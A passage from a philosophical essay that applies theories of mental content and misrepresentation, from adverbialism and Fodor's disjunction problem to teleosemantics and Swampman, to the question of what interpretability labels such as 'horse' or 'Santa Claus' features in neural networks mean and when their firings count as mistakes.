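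This is a natural account of labelling. The label "Santa Claus" would describe the kind of state the network is in when the feature fires, using a word people already understand, rather than report a connection between the feature and a man. Kriegel's version also suggests that the state belongs to the whole network rather than to the feature, since the dragon-thinker is the whole thinker and not a part of him.

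Frank Jackson raised the best-known objection to adverbialism in 1977. Someone who sees a blue triangle next to a red square represents bluely, triangularly, redly and squarely. So does someone who sees a blue square next to a red triangle, yet the two see different things. A network can have exactly this problem. If its activations were only a sum of feature directions,

h = φ(blue) + φ(triangle) + φ(red) + φ(square)

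they would be the same for both pictures, because the order of addition makes no difference. Bourget and Mendelovici reply on behalf of non-relational theories that everyone needs an account of how parts combine. A relational theorist must also explain what makes the proposition about the blue triangle different from a list of its ingredients. The reply seems right, since a network has to bind its concepts together whatever theory of content turns out to be true.

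Dermot Moran raised a related form of Jackson's objection against Brentano. If "dragon-visualizer" is a predicate with no parts, it is hard to explain why anyone who understands "dragon-visualizer" and "horse-seer" can immediately understand "horse-visualizer". Kriegel answers that a thought can have parts that people can distinguish but not separate, like the two halves of an electron. He admits that this is speculative. This answer seems less necessary for a network, because the horse direction can combine with many other directions and researchers can add or remove it.

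### Content as an aspect of the state

Mendelovici defends a broader theory, the aspect view, on which the content of a state is an aspect of the state itself. An aspect might be a property of the state or a part that can't exist without it, so adverbialism is one version of the theory. On this view, thoughts about Santa Claus share a Santa-ish character, which doesn't require a real, non-existent or abstract man.

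It seems to follow that no two people ever have the same content, since each has only the aspects of their own states. Mendelovici accepts this but says two people can have contents of the same type, which is enough for agreement and disagreement. Two language models could likewise have Santa Claus contents of the same type.

Mendelovici favours a version on which original content is the felt character of conscious experience. If networks aren't conscious, then on this version their features have no original content, and any content they have is derived from people. Bourget and Mendelovici mention that Laura Gow has developed a version without this commitment, which would allow unconscious states to have original content.

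The more distinctive part of the view concerns error. People usually assume that the content someone thinks with also sets the conditions under which the thought is true. Mendelovici separates these two roles. Someone can think with an aspect without its setting any truth conditions. For it to set them, the thinker must also accept, at least implicitly, some standard for how states of that kind should match the world. Bourget objects that this is too complicated, because an experience of blue already presents the way something would have to be for the experience to be accurate. The view also risks circularity, since setting a standard for what thoughts refer to seems to require thoughts that already refer to something. Mendelovici answers that people may refer directly to their own contents and work outwards from there. It is strange to say that a horse feature does this. If nothing in the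 network could count as accepting a standard, the feature might have a horse-ish content that was neither true nor false of anything outside.

### Three firings under six theories

The table applies the theories to a Santa Claus feature, to a horse feature that fires on a story with no horse nearby, and to a horse feature that fires at the cow outside the window at night. The last column assumes that the firing amounts to a claim that a horse is there.

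| Theory | What "represents" means in a label | Santa Claus | Horse, none nearby | Cow at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive view | Is related to the thing itself | Nothing represented | Real horses elsewhere | No fact to be related to, so no content |
| Meinong | Is related to an object that may not exist | A bearded man who does not exist | Real horses elsewhere | A horse that does not exist |
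| Abstract contents | Is related to a property or proposition | Properties that nobody has together | The property of being a horse | A proposition that exists but is false |
| Crane | Is about the thing, with no relation required | Santa Claus, who does not exist | Horses | A horse that is not there |
| Adverbialism | Is a state of a certain kind | A Santa-wise state | A horse-wise state | A horse-wise state, correct only if there were a horse |
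| Aspect view | Has a certain aspect | A Santa-ish aspect | A horse-ish aspect | A horse-ish aspect, wrong only by some further standard |

The naive view has trouble with the cow mistaken for a horse as well as with Santa Claus, even though horses exist. There is no horse outside the window, so the false claim that there is one has no fact to be related to. Relating the claim separately to horses and to the place outside the window, both of which exist, doesn't help, because the content would then be a list, and a list can't be false.

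The other five theories all allow a horse feature to be about a horse when it fires at a cow, so none of them gives a reason to call the label "horse" wrong just because no horse was there. The choice among the five matters less to someone who only wants to write labels than to a metaphysician, because each theory has its own reading of "represents" on which the label can be true.

### What a Santa Claus feature tracks

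Correlation can't establish that a feature is about Santa Claus, because his presence never varies. If S is whether he is present and F is whether the feature fires, their mutual information is

I(F; S) = H(S) − H(S | F)

where the two terms are the uncertainty about S before and after F is known, and both are zero. A feature that fires at every man in a red suit with a sack gets the same score as one that fires at random. A score of zero is therefore no evidence against the label either.

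A commenter under *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* replies that the concept can correlate with the cultural idea of Santa Claus. Anyone who said that he was a green furry creature who hates fun would be wrong, and would make bad predictions about what other people say. A feature can carry information about whether a text is about Santa Claus, because this varies between texts. If one text in a hundred is about him and the feature fires on exactly those, its firing carries about 0.08 bits per text, which is all the information there is on that question.

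The reply makes error possible again. If the feature fires on a passage about a fire engine, a researcher can count that as a false activation, because the passage isn't about Santa Claus. People already label features in language models this way, so the reply describes the practice well.

The view that a Santa Claus feature is about texts or a cultural idea gets the feature's subject wrong. Santa Claus is supposed to have a white beard, and a text or a cultural idea is not. If the feature were about texts, a model that used it to complete "Santa Claus has a white" would be attributing beards to texts. The same argument would also make a horse feature in a language model about texts, because it tracks texts about horses just as a Santa Claus feature tracks texts about Santa Claus. Someone could accept that, but then the existence of horses would make no difference to what the horse feature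 is about.

The phrase "texts about Santa Claus" raises a further problem. Some of these texts call him Father Christmas or Saint Nick, and some mention only an empty glass of sherry by the fireplace, so they may have no word in common. They are all about Santa Claus, but that is what a theory of aboutness has to explain. Researchers can sort the texts because they understand them. The correlation can then show that a feature goes with a content that human writers gave to their texts. This may be enough for derived intentionality, the kind that signposts have, but it doesn't explain how anything came to be about Santa Claus in the first place.

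### Halle Berry or anyone who fits

Unlike a feature for Santa Claus, a feature for an actual person has a referent, but other things could be mistaken for that person. Petersen's example of the Halle Berry neuron comes from real recordings. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, found that some neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, respond to strikingly different pictures of the same thing. Caltech's announcement of the work, *Single-Cell Recognition* (2005), adds that a single neuron could respond even to the letters of a name, such as Berry's. According to Scientific American, the Halle Berry neuron also fired at pictures of her masked as Catwoman, as long as the patient knew it was her.

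Petersen adds a hypothetical case that was not part of the experiment, in which the neuron fires at a picture of an impersonator, a woman who looks just like Berry. If the neuron represents Berry herself, the firing is a false activation and probably a mistake, but it is correct if the neuron represents anyone who looks a certain way.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a photograph of Mahatma Gandhi resembles everyone who looks like him, but thoughts about Gandhi are not about his lookalikes. So resemblance is unlikely to be what makes a thought about a particular person. The Halle Berry neuron supports the same conclusion, since it responds to masked pictures of her and to her written name, neither of which shows her face.

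They don't rule out other descriptions, and the neuron might represent the film star who played Catwoman, whoever she is. Bourget and Mendelovici consider a similar case, in which someone secretly replaces an earbud with an exact duplicate and the owner can't tell the difference by looking. One of their characters concludes that his experience was never about that particular earbud, and only represented that there was some particular thing of that shape. Another objects that this isn't how experience seems. Mendelovici comments in a footnote that both are wrong to infer what a content really is from how it seems. With a neuron or a feature, there may be no experience to appeal to in the first place.

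A better test would be to show the patient the same picture but say that the woman in it is an impersonator. If the neuron then stopped firing, no purely visual description could be its whole content. But someone who thinks the neuron's content is a description could add a clause to it, such as "and really is the film star". Recordings can therefore refute one description after another without refuting the general claim that the content is some description.

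The classic arguments against descriptions rely on the fact that people can be wrong about something and still be thinking of it. If historians discovered that Cicero never denounced Catiline, they would have learned something about Cicero, so "Cicero" can't just mean "the orator who denounced Catiline". Likewise, a patient who wrongly believes that Berry was born in Paris can still be thinking of Berry. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed that causal origin, not fit, determines what a concept picks out, which would favour the actress over the impersonator. Their proposal wouldn't help with the concept of Santa Claus, because he doesn't exist and so can't have caused it.

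Fit does seem to matter in extreme cases. Another commenter imagines a child who says that Santa lives in the desert, has a venomous stinger and is closely related to spiders. Most people would say the child is talking about scorpions and has the name wrong.

Some reported firings fit neither explanation. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the neuron known for responding to Jennifer Aniston also responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, without Aniston present. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a neuron that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. The first patient need not have mistaken Kudrow for Aniston, since seeing one star of a series can make people think of another, and thinking of someone absent is not a mistake.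 The label "Jennifer Aniston" might also be too narrow, if the neuron represented *Friends*.

In language models, the problem arises mainly with names. A feature labelled "Halle Berry" might fire on a text about a dentist of that name. It has fired correctly if it represents people called Halle Berry and falsely if it represents the actress, and the label fits both. A description theorist would say that whether it represents the actress depends on what else the network associates with the name, while a causal theorist would say it depends on where the feature came from.

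### Which content a state has

According to adverbialism and the aspect view, for a state to have a content is for the state, or its subject, to be a certain way. Neither view specifies which way. Similarly, we can know that mass is a non-relational property of a body without knowing the mass of any particular body.

On Kriegel's account, people describe an incorrect thought by the object it would have if it were correct. To describe the horse feature's firing at the cow this way, a researcher must already know what would have made the firing correct. This is the disjunction problem again, because "horse-wise" and "horse-or-cow-at-night-wise" are both non-relational descriptions, and both fit all of the feature's firings.

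For human minds, Mendelovici can appeal to experience. On her version of the aspect view, an experience is reddish because of what it is like to have it. Unless networks have experiences, an adverbial theory of features has to explain what a feature is about in some other way, perhaps by what causes it, what function it has, or how it is connected to the rest of the network. An adverbialist can accept any of these explanations, because a relation can determine which non-relational state something is in. For example, a sunburn is a condition of the skin that could outlast the sun, but it counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it. Similarly, a network's state might be horse-wise because of its relation to horses, or to photographs and stories of them, even when the only animal present is a cow.

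## Arguments from error: why correlation alone cannot say which firings are mistakes

If a feature represents horses because of some relation it has to them, the simplest candidate for that relation is correlation. The feature usually fires when there is a horse and usually doesn't otherwise. But the correlation includes both correct and mistaken firings, and nothing in it distinguishes the two.

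### From information to the disjunction problem

Smoke in a forest means fire, and twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree lived twelve years. Philosophers call this natural meaning. It can't be false, because if nothing is burning, the smoke didn't mean fire. Thoughts and sentences can be false, as when someone thinks or says that Colleen has measles and she doesn't. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain the content of thoughts by starting from natural meaning, which he analysed in terms of probability.

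His basic notion is indication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives his later definition, on which a state R indicates a condition C if and only if

C obtains, and P(C | R) = 1

given certain background conditions. Since C has to obtain, nothing can misindicate. If a state's content were simply what it indicates, no state could ever misrepresent anything.

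Once the horse feature has fired at a single cow at night, P(horse | firing) is below 1, so its firings don't indicate horses even when a horse is there. The probability of "horse or cow at night" given a firing is still 1, so on this account the disjunction is the feature's content and the firing at the cow was correct. A theory on which a state represents whatever causes it also rules out mistakes, because the cause of each supposed mistake becomes part of the content. This is the disjunction problem, and Jerry Fodor gave its best-known formulation in 1984.

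An invented example shows how it affects labels. Suppose a researcher runs an image classifier on 1,000 pictures, of which 100 show horses and 10 show cows at night. The feature fires on 95 of the horses, all 10 cows at night and nothing else, for 105 firings in total. Precision and recall are other names for the label's specificity and sensitivity. The table also gives the ordinary statistical correlation and the mutual information between label and firing.

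| Label | Precision | Recall | Correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Horse" | 95/105 = 90.5% | 95/100 = 95% | 0.92 | 0.38 bits |
| "Horse or cow at night" | 105/105 = 100% | 105/110 = 95.5% | 0.97 | 0.46 bits |

The longer label does better in every column, and under it the feature has no false activations. A researcher who chooses labels by fit will therefore choose the longer one and count none of the feature's firings as mistakes.

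Testing on new pictures can rule out labels that fit accidental errors, but not labels that fit systematic ones. The label "horse or cow at night, but not these five horses" fits the original pictures perfectly. If the five misses were flukes, new pictures would show that this label is wrong. But the feature will fire at new cows at night too, so new pictures won't rule out "horse or cow at night".

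A researcher might still prefer "horse" because it is simpler. That seems a reasonable policy for writing labels, but the simplicity depends partly on English. In a language with one short word for "horse or cow at night", the preference would reverse even though the network was the same.

### Other measures of correlation

Perhaps the trouble is with precision and not with correlation in general. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examined theories on which probabilities alone determine content. A theory that picks the content with the highest precision always favours the disjunction over its parts, because every horse is also a horse-or-cow-at-night. Some other measures can avoid this. For example, a theory might pick the content that makes a firing most probable:

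choose the X with the highest P(firing | X)

In the invented example, this measure gives an absurd result. The feature fires on 100% of cows at night, 95% of horses, and 95.5% of things that are either, so its content would be "cow at night". If only five of the ten cows had triggered it, the figures would be 50%, 95% and 90.9%, and the content would be "horse". So this measure allows for error only when the feature fires on a smaller share of cows at night than of horses.

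Robert Rupert's best test theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, uses a similar measure but considers only natural kinds, such as horses and cows. "Cow at night" isn't a natural kind. If the pictures include another 40 cows in daylight, the feature fires at 10 of 50 cows, or 20%, and at 95% of horses, so it represents horses. The restriction also means that the theory doesn't cover a feature for a single bridge or for sycophancy. It may still be too loose, because the encyclopedia treats particular sentences as possible natural kinds. A child who has seldom met a pig might think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing one, and the theory could then imply that the child's thought represents the question.

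The distality problem also arises, which is how to decide how far back along a chain of causes the content lies. A horse causes a pattern of pixels, and the pattern causes the firing. Suppose the same pattern occurs in the 95 horse pictures and the 10 cow pictures that trigger the feature, and nowhere else. The firing is certain given the pattern but only 95% probable given a horse, so if a feature represents its most reliable trigger, this one represents the pattern of pixels. The cow pictures contain that pattern, so firing on them is again not an error.

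Roche and Sober proved that this happens whenever the intermediate cause carries all of the earlier cause's influence and they meet some modest conditions on the probabilities. Of the eight basic theories and 240 combinations they checked, some could handle the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could handle both. A further, rather contrived theory, which compares the squares of probabilities, passed both tests but failed a stricter version in which each kind of trigger raises the probability of firing, as horses and cows at night both do here. Roche and Sober don't conclude that the approach is hopeless, since there are measures that nobody has tried, though passing their tests would be a minor victory. Their result is strong evidence against getting content from correlation alone, but it doesn't prove that no measure could do it.

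Agreement between networks doesn't show which firings are mistakes either. Minyoung Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) is that large networks come to organise their inputs in similar ways because they all approximate the structure of one reality. The evidence is that inputs with similar activations in one network tend to have similar activations in another. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that this sort of evidence can't show what the activations represent. If two classifiers both mistake cows at night for horses, the shared error raises the measured agreement just as a shared success would. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that much of the reported agreement disappeared after a correction for chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow.

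### Normal conditions

Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977 that a state's content depends only on what causes it under suitable conditions. A tree adds one ring a year unless the weather is very bad, so people who count rings to tell its age assume the weather was never that bad. Likewise, if good light is a suitable condition and only horses trigger a feature in good light, the feature's content is *horse*, and a firing at a cow in the dark is an error.

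Fodor accepted for the sake of argument that such a state means *horse* in daylight, and asked why it should mean the same at night. It could mean *horse* by day and *horse or cow* by night, in which case both firings are correct. In the worked example, the daylight pictures include no cows at night, so "horse" and "horse or cow at night" apply to exactly the same pictures, and both labels have 100% precision. Leaving out the night pictures removes the evidence against "horse" but provides none against "horse or cow at night".

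It is also hard to say why daylight is the normal condition, since a security camera may be most useful in the dark. If daylight is normal because the feature identifies horses correctly in daylight, the account relies on correct firing, which it was supposed to explain.

In his 1981 book, Dretske appealed instead to a period of learning. A teacher makes sure that the pupil's state responds to dogs and not to foxes, and any later response to a fox is a mistake. Fodor objected that a fox would have triggered the state if one had appeared just before the lessons ended, so the pupil could equally well have learned *dog or fox*. Appealing to what the teacher meant to teach doesn't help, because intentions also have content, which the theory is supposed to explain. Fodor also doubted that learning has a clear end. A network's training can have one, but his objection about the fox would still apply.

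### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution starts from the thought that cows trigger the horse feature only because horses do. He requires a lawlike connection between horses and the feature, and he requires every other trigger to depend on that connection without its depending on them. For the cow, this gives two conditionals:

- If horses no longer triggered the feature, cows at night would no longer trigger it.
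- If cows at night no longer triggered the feature, horses still would.

The connection with cows therefore depends on the connection with horses, not the other way round. The dependence also has to hold at a single time. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell only because they had earlier salivated at food, but salivation doesn't mean food.

One merit of Fodor's theory is that it covers thoughts that are triggered by something other than their referent but aren't mistakes. Someone who hears "What kind of animal is named Fido?" may think of a dog without mistaking the question for a dog. A theory of content still has to explain why the thought means *dog* and not *dog or question about Fido*. Fodor can answer that the question brings dogs to mind only because dogs trigger the same mental state.

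Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 1994 that hardly any brain state meets Fodor's condition, because an electrode could trigger almost any state, whether or not the thing that state represents would. The same objection applies to networks. Researchers can use steering to force a coffee feature to fire whether or not text about coffee would activate it, so on a literal reading of the theory the feature has no content. A defender could count only triggers that arrive through the network's input, but would need to justify this without already assuming which triggers matter to content.

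The effect of cows on the feature presumably depends on the effect of horses because a cow at night looks like a horse. But the effect of horses depends on their appearance too. If horses began to look like giraffes, they would no longer trigger the feature, while anything with the old appearance still would. By Fodor's own test, the feature therefore represents the look of a horse, which the cow at night has.

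The theory can deal with some things that don't exist, since a law can connect the property of being a unicorn with a state even if there are no unicorns. This doesn't help with Santa Claus, because laws connect properties and he is supposed to be an individual. A causal theorist could instead follow Russell and build the concept of Santa Claus out of simpler concepts.

### Functions and malfunctions

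According to teleosemantics, a state can still represent horses when it fires in response to a cow, just as a heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts this explanation of error as an advantage over rival theories. The height of a column of mercury depends on both temperature and air pressure, so people could use it to measure either. If the mercury rises because the air pressure has changed, the reading is wrong when the column is used as a thermometer but might be right when it is used as a pressure gauge.

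People decide what thermometers are for, but a theory of original content can't rely on anyone's decisions, so most teleosemantic theories appeal to history. Roughly, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that explains why the kind survived. Hearts have persisted because they pumped blood, so pumping blood is their function and the thumping noise is a by-product.

In 1986 Dretske revised his theory so that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He applied it to ocean-floor bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field and direct them down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held above them draws them up into oxygenated water, which kills them. The bacteria's magnets have misrepresented if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction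 of the local magnetic field. The magnets helped earlier bacteria by indicating both, and Dretske concluded that this wasn't a clear case of error.

A comment under *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises a similar difficulty for the horse example. If our ancestors never saw a cow at night, evolution never selected against firing at one, so it is unclear why past selection should make the state a broken horse detector rather than a working detector of horses and of cows at night. The commenter wonders whether future selection could settle this. On that view, the original firing was a malfunction if a friend points out the cow's horns and the state then stops responding to cows. But then whether the firing was a mistake depends on whether someone later corrects it.

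### Users, producers and tasks

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a representation's content depends on how it is used. A producer makes the representation, and one or more consumers respond to it. Its content is the condition that has to hold for the consumers to do their job in the way that explains why they exist. For example, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. The splash means danger at that time and place, because diving helped earlier beavers when there was danger and wasted their energy when there wasn't. The splash doesn't have to be a reliable sign of danger, as long as it was right often enough for diving in response to help beavers overall.

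In a classifier, the consumers are the later layers that use the feature's value to give an answer. If those layers owe their form to occasions on which the feature fired at horses, the content is *horse* and the cow is an error. (Whether training gives a network's parts functions of this kind is a separate dispute.)

The main objection is that a state's use can give it a content that seems unrelated to what it responds to. Paul Pietroski imagines animals called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a state that responds to red. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf nearby, though the kimu may be unable to recognise a snorf and would willingly run into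 a crowd of them to see a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and replies that what a state represents can differ from what triggers it, since an animal can recognise food even though being nutritious has no particular look.

Karen Neander bases a state's content on the function of the sensory system that produces it. The system has the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states, and each state represents what the system has the function of responding to in that way. On her theory, the kimu's state represents red. To explain why the state represents the object rather than the light coming from it, she adds that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse.

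However, a system can only have been selected for responses it was able to make, which seems to make it harder to call the firing at the cow a mistake. If a classifier responds only to a visible shape that horses usually have, and the cow at night has that shape too, the system that produces the feature has performed its function. Neander's theory still allows some mistakes, such as when a grey patch looks red to a person because of its surroundings. Her theory is also limited to perception. People can think about tomorrow, but no sensory system could respond to it, so most features of a language model would need some other theory.

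Nicholas Shea combines use and correlation. He asks what task a system performs and which relations between its internal states and the world explain its success. Correlations matter only if they help explain that success. The outcomes that count as success must be robust, meaning that the system achieves them from a range of inputs. Something must also have stabilised them, such as natural selection, learning or their contribution to the system's survival.

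Of these theories, Shea's gives the clearest answer to the worked example. The classifier's task is to sort pictures by whether they show horses, and the feature's correlation with horses helps explain why the classifier gets 95 horse pictures right. The label "horse or cow at night" fits the feature's firings better because it also covers ten cow pictures, but the feature helps the classifier get those ten wrong. The cows don't belong in the feature's content because they explain none of the classifier's success.

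This answer depends on the task. Suppose a farmer had developed the same classifier to warn of large animals on a road, and it had succeeded with horses by day and cows at night. The disjunction would then describe its content much better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics think Shea's conditions are too easy to meet. His theory may also make contents too specific, because success usually requires more than the thing represented. For example, a classifier might need the picture to be in focus, but its horse feature doesn't seem to represent "horse in focus".

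### What the frog's eye tells the frog

Philosophers have tested these theories most often on the frog, which feeds itself by snapping at small, dark, moving things that are mostly flies. Something in the frog's visual system represents its prey, but theorists disagree about how.

Fodor supposed, unrealistically, that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at flies then helps the frog exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so selection can't have favoured one over the other. The problem remains even if the match is imperfect. The visual system responded to moving specks, which helped the frog catch them, which fed it. Each step contributed to the frog's survival, so each could arguably count as part of the function.

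Millikan's theory gives the content as frog food, because the frog's prey-catching system can only do its job if there is food. Neander's gives it as something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system can't respond to how nutritious a speck is. Nicholas Agar combines these into small, dark, moving frog food. Manolo Martínez argues that the content is the natural kind that explains why these properties go together, which would be flies. The table shows what each proposal implies if the frog snaps at a dark pellet rolling past, or at an edible beetle that is also small and dark.

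| Proposed content | Rolling pellet | Edible beetle |
|---|---|---|
| Frog food (Millikan) | error | correct |
| Something small, dark and moving (Neander) | correct | correct |
| Small, dark, moving frog food (Agar) | error | correct |
| A fly (Martínez) | error | error |

All four proposals fit the same record of what the frog has snapped at and the same history of its species. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, an overview of the literature, names this indeterminacy as the main objection to such theories. Millikan's and Neander's theories each give a definite answer, but the frog's behavior and history give no reason to prefer one over the other. Neander defends hers by appealing to the science of vision, where explanations start from the visible properties of things.

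Others accept the indeterminacy. Daniel Dennett thinks it is harmless, and Karl Bergman compares it to vagueness. The frog's state may have no exact content, just as no exact number of hairs makes a man bald. On Bergman's view, this wouldn't make human beliefs indeterminate in the same way.

The candidates for what the horse feature refers to include *horse* and *horse-shaped thing*. If the feature's function doesn't decide between them, there may be no fact about whether firing at a cow that looks just like a horse was an error, though firing at a teapot would be an error on either reading. Function may therefore establish that some firings are mistakes while leaving others unsettled, probably including the one at the cow.

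### A classifier made by accident

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and talks to his friends, who notice nothing odd. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing. On a theory that bases functions on history, none of his parts has a function, and so none of his brain states is about anything. The theory therefore implies that he can't be mistaken, even if he shouts "Horse!" when there is a cow outside the window.

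The network version would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained classifier's weights exactly. An ordinary copy of the weights wouldn't work, because its match with the original is no accident. The two classifiers would have the same activations and outputs for every picture. On a purely historical theory, it is a mistake for the trained classifier's horse feature to fire at the cow, but the same firing in the accidental classifier is not a mistake. Nobody could tell which firing was the mistake by examining the weights or activations.

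In defence of teleosemantics, Neander argues that people attribute functions to Swampman out of habit, because in nature anything so well organised has always resulted from selection or design. She and Millikan also compare content with water. People in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, although such water was never possible, and Swampman's thoughts may likewise be imaginable but impossible. David Papineau grants that Swampman might have thoughts but takes teleosemantics to be a theory of what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen.

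Some theories give history a smaller role. Shea accepts that Swampman has no definite content at first but thinks he could acquire it once he began to interact with his surroundings and learn from his successes and failures. Landau and Keren find this encouraging for language models, which didn't evolve but did learn. Bence Nanay abandons history altogether. On his account, roughly, a part's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's states have content immediately. This account is harder to apply to a classifier, which doesn't survive or reproduce, and Nanay's critics dispute it even for organisms.

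The Swampman case shows a limitation of historical theories without refuting them. Under these theories, a mistaken firing differs from a correct one only if some fact about the feature's past makes the difference, and a researcher who has only the finished network may be unable to find that fact.

### Prediction as the standard

A commenter who rejects the appeal to function in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposes instead that a firing at a cow at night is mistaken if and only if it causes the observer to predict badly, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. An observer who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong. If the observer had thought brown fur and black and white patches equally likely, the state might have meant "horse or cow at night".

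This distinguishes features that correlation can't, because two features could fire on exactly the same pictures and still lead to different expectations about the next picture. It also works for Swampman, who would be as surprised by the cow as anyone else. The commenter adds that people can be right or wrong about things that have no bearing on survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet.

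The standard suits the denoising network in Wentworth's example particularly well, because researchers can compare its cleaned-up picture with the original pixel by pixel. If the horse vector makes the picture less like the original, it has made the output worse. Researchers can measure this without first deciding what the vector means.

But it isn't obvious what counts as a bad prediction. In the worked example, 95 of the 105 firings are at horses, so a system that assigns a 90% probability to a horse at every firing is almost perfectly calibrated. Its prediction isn't necessarily bad when the animal turns out to be a cow, just as a forecast of a 90% chance of rain isn't necessarily bad when the day stays dry.

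Correct firings can also lead to bad predictions. Suppose someone has painted a horse with black and white patches. An observer who correctly takes it for a horse in the dark might expect brown fur and be surprised when the light comes on. A defender of the standard can say that only predictions about whether it is a horse should count, but picking those out requires already knowing that the state is about horses, which the standard was supposed to help determine.

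Conversely, a firing may be wrong without affecting any prediction. If later layers detect the horns and cancel the horse feature's effect, the classifier outputs "cow", and by this standard the feature made no mistake. That standard is sensible for judging the classifier as a whole, but a researcher who wants to know what the feature represents may still want to say that it was wrong and that later layers corrected the error.

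Language models complicate the standard further because they predict text. If the narrator of a story mistakes a cow for a horse, an active horse feature may help the model correctly predict that the next word is "horse", even though the story contains no horse.

### Mistakes that never vary

In all these examples of error, the state is sometimes right. Angela Mendelovici argues that a state could be wrong every time, and in the same way. She calls this reliable misrepresentation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives colour as her main candidate. Some philosophers think that nothing is really coloured and that surfaces merely reflect light in different ways. If so, an experience of red always misrepresents the surface, even if red-looking surfaces consistently cause it.

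Mendelovici objects to any theory that bases content on tracking (responding systematically to something in the world), not just to causal theories, as Adams and Aizawa (2021) point out in *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*. If a state has to track redness in order to represent it, and there is no redness, the state must represent something else, perhaps a way of reflecting light, and it is then right every time. Her argument requires only that colours might be unreal, because whether they exist is a question about surfaces and light that a theory of content shouldn't settle in advance.

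A feature could in principle fire at all cows at night and at nothing else, while the rest of the network always treats its firing as a sign of a horse. The label "cow at night" would then have 100% precision and recall. On a tracking theory, the feature is correct every time and the layers that use it are at fault. Someone who looks at its effects might instead call it a horse feature that is always wrong. Theories based on past success have trouble with this second description, because the feature has never helped the network deal with a horse. Marc Artiga has defended teleosemantics against Mendelovici's examples, and she has replied, so the dispute is unresolved.

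Her other example is a creature that represents certain objects as heavy in themselves, not because of gravity. There is no such property, so the creature is always wrong. On Earth the mistake does no harm, because the same objects are hard to lift every time. The creature could reasonably infer that they would be just as hard to lift on the moon, and it would be surprised there. By the prediction standard, its first mistake comes on the moon. According to Mendelovici, it had been misrepresenting the objects all along, and that explains why it expected the wrong thing.

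## Arguments over what gives a feature its content: training, use or internal structure

People decide what a smoke alarm is for before they build it, but a network's horse feature forms during training without anyone designing it, and researchers find it afterwards. If the feature has a function, and so a standard by which its firings can be wrong, that function might come from the training that produced it or from the people who use the finished network. Or the feature's content might depend mainly on its relations to the network's other states. Whether a firing was a mistake sometimes depends on which of these answers is right.

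### What training selects for

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare training with natural selection. Training adjusts a network's weights, the stored numbers that determine how each layer transforms its activations, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Weights that reduce the loss tend to stay, much as traits that help an animal tend to spread, and the weights' function is whatever they do to reduce the loss. Mutations are random, whereas a training algorithm changes the weights in whichever direction lowers the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that this difference doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because both processes establish a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

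The comparison is plausible, but it applies most directly to weights. A feature is a pattern in the activations that the weights produce, and the sparse autoencoder that identifies it was trained separately, with a different loss. An element of the autoencoder's dictionary therefore gets a function from the model's training only if it corresponds to something the model uses.

A language model's first stage of training, pre-training, consists of predicting the next token of existing text. The usual loss for each token is

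loss = −log₂ P(actual next token | preceding text)

so a model that gave the actual token a probability of one half has a loss of one bit. Whether the text is true makes no difference to the formula.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses an invented case to show why a model's task matters. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, hardly anyone hears about it, and a model keeps completing "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name capitals, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw". Williams favours the view that a system's task depends on what stabilised its behaviour in the past, so a model that has only been pre-trained has the task of predicting text.

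That leaves open what a model's features represent. A model might keep track of the real capitals to predict text, and depart from them when the writer seems bad at geography. It might instead rely only on which words go together. To support the first possibility, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained networks on symbols from an artificial process. The process moved between hidden states, and each state made some symbols more likely than others. The networks received only the symbols, but their activations encoded how probable each hidden state was. The activations also carried more information about future symbols than the networks needed to predict the next one.

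So training a model to predict text can favour features that track the causes of the text, including the writer's beliefs. In the Kraków case, the next word depends on which city the writer believes is the capital. A model that relied on the real capital would predict worse. Pre-training therefore seems to favour content like *what writers take to be the capital* over *the capital*, though for most countries the two are the same city.

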